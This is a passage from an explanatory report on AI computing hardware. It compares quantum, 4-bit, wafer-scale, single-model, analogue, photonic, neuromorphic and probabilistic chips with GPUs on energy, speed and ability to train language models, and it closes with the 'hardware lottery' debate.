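Even if Starling arrives on time, it will be tiny by AI standards. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices by the N² method would take at least 100 million operations, the most Starling could run in one calculation. An H100 multiplies them in about two milliseconds. Zhao's method would need only a third of Starling's qubits, but probably too many operations. With 10,000 entries, 10 lookups and a permitted error of 10%, it would need about 10 million samples. Markidis's circuits use about a thousand gates per sample, so the total would be about 10 billion operations, a hundred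 times Starling's limit. Better circuits could reduce this number a great deal.

### Data for other AI models

Quantum computers are more likely to help AI by simulating molecules and materials than by training neural networks. Interacting electrons in a molecule obey quantum mechanics, and the number of amplitudes needed to describe them exactly can grow exponentially with the number of electrons. An ordinary computer has to store or approximate those amplitudes, while a quantum computer can represent them in its qubits. Chemists usually want a single number, such as an energy, so reading out the answer is much less of a problem than it is in training.

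A developer could turn such numbers into training data by having a quantum computer calculate the energies of a few thousand molecules that ordinary approximations get wrong, then training an ordinary neural network to predict the energies of millions of others. Tomašev and colleagues cite proofs that adding data from quantum computers to a training set can let an ordinary model solve problems that it otherwise couldn't. They recommend that quantum machine learning focus on scientific problems with quantum data, partly because this avoids loading large ordinary data sets.

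At present, AI helps quantum computing more than quantum computing helps AI. Google's AlphaQubit is a neural network that uses a quantum computer's error checks to infer which errors probably occurred. The second version takes less than a microsecond per round of checks, and this speed matters because errors accumulate while the machine waits. AI also helps to design better error-correcting codes and to tune the pulses that control the qubits.

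Quantum computers would produce little data at first. If one calculation takes an hour, a machine produces fewer than 9,000 results a year. That could be enough to correct a chemistry model trained mostly on approximations that take less computation, but it would add almost nothing to the trillions of tokens that a language model learns from.

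## Whether other new kinds of chip could replace or extend GPUs

Most other rivals to the GPU do the same calculations but aim to use less energy or respond faster. A few are already in commercial use, but none has displaced GPUs and TPUs from training large models. The physical case for a new chip is much stronger for answering users than for training.

### Why moving a number costs more than multiplying it

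*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists the energy used by each part of Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. A 16-bit operation takes 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so a multiplication and an addition together take 1.4. Reading one byte from main memory takes about 105 picojoules. A 16-bit parameter fills two bytes, so reading it takes about 150 times as much energy as using it in one multiplication and addition.

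Newer memory uses only somewhat less energy per bit. On the A100, the memory stack uses 4.6 picojoules per bit, and moving the bit across the GPU uses another 8.5. *RPU* (2026) gives 3.44 picojoules per bit for the memory stacks in more recent GPUs.

When an A100 runs a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters for a single user, it reads 14 gigabytes per token, which takes about 1.5 joules, while the arithmetic takes about 0.01 joules. If it answers 150 users at once, it can read the parameters once for all of them, and the reading energy per token also falls to about 0.01 joules. In pretraining, thousands of tokens share each reading, so fetching parameters takes very little of the energy. A chip that avoids memory traffic therefore helps most when a provider wants fast answers for few users at a time. It also helps with long conversations, because each user has a separate KV cache to read.

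### Fewer bits per number

Developers can reduce memory traffic on existing kinds of chip by using shorter numbers. A 4-bit number creates a quarter of the traffic of a 16-bit one, and Nvidia's Rubin does twice as many 4-bit operations a second as 8-bit ones.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives each group of 16 numbers a shared scale. The values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. If the largest number in a group is 0.030, the scale is about 0.030/6 = 0.005. To store 0.012, the chip divides it by 0.005 to get 2.4, then rounds to 2, which represents 0.010.

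Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that training with fewer bits has much the same effect as making the model smaller. In the parameter term of the three-term law, they replaced N with an effective number of parameters:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ)).

P is the number of bits and γ is a fitted constant. The full law has one such factor each for the parameters, the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and the KV cache.

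If γ were 2 for both parameters and activations (an invented value), and we ignored the third factor, each of the other two factors would be 0.98 at 8 bits and 0.86 at 4 bits. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters would then be worth about 67 billion at 8 bits and 52 billion at 4. By the corrected three-term law, moving from 8 bits to 4 would raise the loss by about 0.008. If chips ran twice as fast at 4 bits, the doubled compute would lower the loss by about 0.018, so the change would be worthwhile.

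Kumar and colleagues estimated from their fitted constants that the best training precision is about 7 or 8 bits. They also found that reducing precision only after training does more damage to models trained on more text. Their largest models had 1.7 billion parameters.

4-bit training did better in a later and much larger test. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a model with 12 billion parameters learned from 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. Its loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit version. There was a small gap late in training, which shrank when the final phase switched back to 16 bits. The shared scales are one likely reason for the better result. But the run took about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/350 of Grok 4's pretraining. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares 4-bit methods on medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions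 hold for larger production runs. Developers can halve the number of bits only twice more before reaching one, so they can't repeat this gain for long.

### Keeping the whole model on the chip

Chip makers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into dozens of chips, but Cerebras keeps the wafer whole as a single chip. *MeshRT* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's WSE-3 as a grid of about 900,000 small cores with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among them. Together the cores can read 21 petabytes a second, about 1,100 times as much as a Rubin GPU reads from its main memory. The parameters stay in place while a token's numbers move across the wafer. The cores in one region multiply those numbers by the parameters they hold and pass partial sums to their neighbours. The result then moves to the region that holds the next layer.

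*WaferLLM* (2025) compared the previous Cerebras wafer with an A100 made by the same process. The wafer generated tokens 38 times as fast but produced only 1.7 times as many per joule. When multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers, it was 22 times as energy-efficient as the A100. Much of that advantage probably disappears in a full model because most of the wafer is idle while one token passes through the layers. The wafer does ordinary digital arithmetic, so it doesn't add the errors of an analogue chip.

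It is hard to fill the wafer with many users' requests, because the cores share no memory and a central scheduler would be slow to reach them all. If the software fixes each batch of eight users in advance, 45–68% of the computation goes to padding shorter answers. He and colleagues built the scheduling decisions into each core's program, which raised throughput by up to 56 times compared with WaferLLM. On models of up to 120 billion parameters, they report a delay per token 4.5 to 7 times shorter than on Nvidia's H200, although they combined measurements of parts to get the full-model figures.

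Capacity is the main limit. Kimi K3's parameters alone, at 1.4 terabytes, would need 32 wafers. According to 虎嗅网's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026), a Chinese business article, this kind of memory has stopped shrinking with each new manufacturing process, and data moves on and off a wafer at only 150 gigabytes a second. That is enough to pass on a token's numbers, which take up about 14 kilobytes in a model as wide as K3, but refilling the wafer with new parameters would take 0.3 seconds, too long to do for every token.

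Wafer-scale chips are already in commercial use. Cerebras serves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, according to the company's announcement, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026). In December 2026, Cerebras and Nvidia agreed to combine their machines. Nvidia's GPUs will process the prompt, which involves many tokens at once and so keeps their arithmetic units busy, and Cerebras's wafers will generate the answer. In this arrangement, the wafers extend the GPUs but also depend on them. *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job* (Peddie, 2026) reports that customer deployments have begun.

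The start-up Taalas goes further by building one model's parameters permanently into the silicon. Its HC1 chip runs Llama 3.1 8B at about 17,000 tokens a second on 200 watts, according to company figures repeated in Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). That is about 12 millijoules per token, roughly what the A100 would use on the arithmetic alone. If the figures are right, the chip eliminates nearly all the energy used to fetch parameters. Serving hundreds of users at once brings a GPU much closer to this energy per token, but not to the HC1's speed for each user.

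AMD announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas, a startup that builds AI models directly into chips (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon*). Any change to the model beyond small add-ons requires a new chip, and a year-old model is already well behind newer ones. As a compromise, *Exstill* (2026) proposes building the chip around one model design but loading the parameters from outside, so that a retrained model of the same design would run on the same chip.

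### Multiplying with currents and light

Analogue in-memory chips store each parameter as the conductance of a memory cell, meaning how easily current flows through it. The inputs arrive as voltages. The current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents on a shared wire add up. If two cells on a wire receive voltages of 5 and 6 and have conductances of 1 and 3, the wire carries 5 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 23 units of current. A large array does all its sums at once without moving any parameters.

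The difficulties are noise and conversion. Cells differ slightly, and their conductance drifts over time. Converters must also turn digital inputs into voltages and turn the resulting currents back into digital numbers. An array with n rows and n columns does n² multiplications for 2n conversions. A 16 × 16 array therefore does 8 multiplications per conversion, and a 512 × 512 array does 256. Larger arrays use converters more efficiently, but each wire adds up the errors of more cells.

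Parameter density is improving. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes a flash-memory building block that holds 4.8 million parameters per square millimetre. At that density, a model with 8 billion parameters would fit on about 1,700 square millimetres, the area of two very large chips, and Kimi K3 would fill about eight wafers. There is less evidence that large models run accurately on such hardware. In 2023 IBM ran a speech-recognition model with about 45 million parameters on five analogue chips, with accuracy close to the software version's. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) proposes a way to adapt language models to such chips without retraining all their parameters.

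Photonic chips do the multiplication with light. In the small chip used for *Photonic Spiking Graph Neural Network for Energy-Efficient Structured Data Processing* (2025), a modulator converts the inputs into light signals. The light then passes through a mesh of interferometers, which split and recombine it in proportions set by the parameters. Detectors convert the outgoing light back into electrical signals.

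Light is fast and loses little energy, but converting signals to and from light takes time and power, and the arrays are tiny. In *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026), a 16 × 16 array did the matrix operations of BERT-mini, a four-layer language model trained to sort news articles. Its accuracy was 0.905, compared with 0.930 on electronic hardware. The experimenters cut every matrix into 16 × 16 pieces and ran them one after another. One 7,168 × 7,168 matrix, as wide as Kimi K3, would need about 200,000 pieces. Electronic memory would have to hold the partial results in between, which would bring back much of the data movement that light was supposed to avoid.

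Claims about the energy efficiency of photonic chips should be read with caution. Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal (2026), in *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training*, report 220 to 330 times the energy efficiency of a GPU at 94.5% accuracy on the MNIST digits. They calculated the chip's power by adding up the power of its components, and they compared it with a GPU processing one image at a time, which leaves most of the GPU idle. Many of the chips surveyed in *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) had arrays of only 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 and ran similarly small tasks.

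### Computing only when something changes

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's neurons, which signal only occasionally. Each core holds some artificial neurons and their parameters. A neuron adds up incoming signals and sends a message, called a spike, when the total passes a threshold. The core does no work for inputs that are zero. The amount of work saved therefore depends on how many inputs are zero, and ordinary language models have few zeros.

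In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a model designed to suit a neuromorphic chip. Each of its 370 million parameters can take only three values (negative, zero or positive), so the model needs additions but almost no multiplications. Running across 24 chips, it used 405 millijoules per token. Two ordinary language models, with 400 and 500 million parameters, used at least 719 and 785 millijoules per token respectively on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU for devices.

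The comparison favors Loihi in two ways. The 500-million-parameter model averaged 51.1% on six language tests, while the Loihi model scored 39.8% in a simulation on a GPU. The Jetson models also used 16-bit numbers, and shorter numbers would have reduced their memory traffic. When reading long prompts, a GPU can process many tokens at once, and an H100 running the same 370-million-parameter model used as little as 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 on Loihi.

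Most energy figures for spiking models are calculated rather than measured on a chip. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) surveyed 17 papers on large spiking models and found none that had measured energy on neuromorphic hardware. Most counted additions and multiplied by a standard energy per addition, leaving out the energy used to read parameters, send messages between cores and power idle circuits. Oh and Lee estimate that three of the published models would use at least 10 to 26 times the reported energy on Loihi 2. Their simulator is uncertain, since its energy estimate for one test program was too low by a factor of at least 11. But the Loihi experiment also found that energy use had been underestimated, as the 24-chip system used 6.9 times as much energy per token as single-chip measurements had suggested.

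Training can create more zeros. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, trained the same model to set small activations to zero, which eliminated about 80% of the multiply-and-add steps and lowered its average test score from 41.9% to 39.7%. They project that the new version would write 5.4 times as fast on Loihi, but they haven't run it there. Size is another obstacle. Intel's largest Loihi 2 system, with 1,152 chips, has room for 128 billion connections. If every parameter takes one connection, Kimi K3 would need 22 such systems. *SpikeToken* (2026), which argues for neuromorphic language models, says the hardware isn't ready for large ones.

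### Using noise to draw samples

Probabilistic chips, also called thermodynamic chips, use the random fluctuations that other chips suppress. Their basic unit is the p-bit, which keeps switching between −1 and 1. The probability that it takes the value 1 is

1 / (1 + e^(−2x)),

where x is the unit's own bias plus the sum of its neighbours' values, each multiplied by an adjustable coupling. With no bias and two neighbours at 1, each with a coupling of 0.5, x is 1 and the probability is 88%. To use the chip, a program fixes some p-bits as inputs, lets the others switch many times and reads them as a random sample. Training adjusts the biases and couplings so that likely samples resemble the data.

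In *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026), Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues describe Z1, a chip from their company, Extropic, with about 250,000 p-bits. They estimate that updating every p-bit once takes 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, which is about a thousandth as much energy per p-bit as one multiplication and addition on an A100. But reading or writing a bit takes about a thousand times as much energy as a sampling step, so the chip saves energy only if it takes many steps between readings. All the demonstrations in the paper ran in software.

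The measured evidence is far more modest. *A Framework for Stochastic Differentiable Programming* (2026) used a p-bit on Extropic's earlier X0 chip to supply random bits for a problem with eight two-valued variables, which has only 256 possible states. After 20,000 samples, the results were as accurate as with random numbers from software, so the chip's noise is good enough to use. An ordinary program did the rest of the work, and the test doesn't show whether the chip would be useful for language models.

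*Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) calculates an energy advantage of more than 10⁷ for recognizing handwritten digits, if someone built the hardware. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) claims an advantage of more than 100-fold for models similar to the Transformer, with Z1 working alongside conventional chips. Neither figure was measured on a working system. Language models also suit this hardware poorly, because they draw only one random sample per token and nearly all their computation is the ordinary arithmetic before it.

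### Which designs can train a model?

Training changes the parameters at every step, which removes much of the advantage of fixing them in place. A chip built for a single model can't change them at all. An analogue chip would have to rewrite its cells constantly, and a cell accurate only to 1% can't reliably store a correction of 0.01%. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) gives drift and sensitivity to numerical error as reasons why training on analogue chips is harder than serving.

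| Design | Furthest stage reached | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic on GPUs | Deployed | 12 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens |
| Wafer-scale | Deployed | Language models of up to 13 billion parameters in 2023 |
| Single-model | Working chip for an 8-billion-parameter model | Impossible |
| Neuromorphic | 370-million-parameter language model | Trained on GPUs |
| Analogue | 45-million-parameter speech model | Harder than serving |
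| Photonic | Four-layer language model | A toy logic problem (XOR) |
| Probabilistic | Eight-variable problem; larger ones only simulated | Mostly simulated |

A chip that only serves models could still help with training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes long attempts and then learns from them, and the writing step leaves GPUs waiting for data from memory. Wafers could produce the attempts while GPUs update the parameters, provided the wafers reload the new parameters often enough, which a single-model chip couldn't do.

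### The hardware lottery

Perhaps these chips look weak partly because researchers designed today's models for GPUs. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. As chips become more specialized, trying an idea that doesn't fit them becomes more expensive. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this argument to language models. Chips built for Transformers could lead the industry to neglect designs that might prove better in the long run, such as those that produce text by diffusion.

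*SymbolicLight V1* (2026) shows the effect in a small benchmark, which compared a spiking language model with 194 million parameters to a version of GPT-2 with 201 million. On a GPU, GPT-2 generated four times as many tokens a second as the spiking model. On an ordinary processor, which is less specialized for matrix multiplication, it generated only 1.24 times as many. A researcher with only the GPU would have judged the spiking model much more harshly than one with only the ordinary processor. But the spiking model was slower on both machines, so the hardware lottery doesn't explain the whole gap.

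The usual argument is that rivals to GPUs lose for sound economic reasons. GPU performance per dollar has been rising by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so a chip designed to be four times better on that measure loses its advantage if it takes three and a half years to reach customers. Nvidia can also spread its design costs over enormous sales. A new chip needs years of software tuning, which GPUs have already had. When Karfakis and colleagues modelled doubling a GPU's memory, bandwidth or arithmetic speed, no change saved more than 6% of the energy per token under the old settings. Re-tuning how the work was divided raised the saving to as much as 31%.

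GPU makers can also acquire new technology from other companies. Nvidia spent $20 billion to absorb the team of Groq, another maker of fast inference chips, according to Peake in *AI Chip Architectures*. AMD formed a partnership to get similar technology, according to Amir (2026) in *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode*. Peake lists GPUs, TPU-like chips, Cerebras's wafers and Groq's chips as the designs that have won real deployment. All are digital and run existing models.

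This reply explains why rivals fail in the market, but it doesn't refute Hooker, because software and sales volume are what determine the winners of the hardware lottery. Researchers can improve a new chip's chances by writing algorithms for it before it is common, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends and as researchers did in the Loihi experiment. Nobody knows whether a much better combination of model and chip is going unexplored. Convincing evidence would be a chip that beat a fully loaded GPU at equal accuracy on a model with billions of parameters, counting the energy used for conversion, memory and idle circuits.
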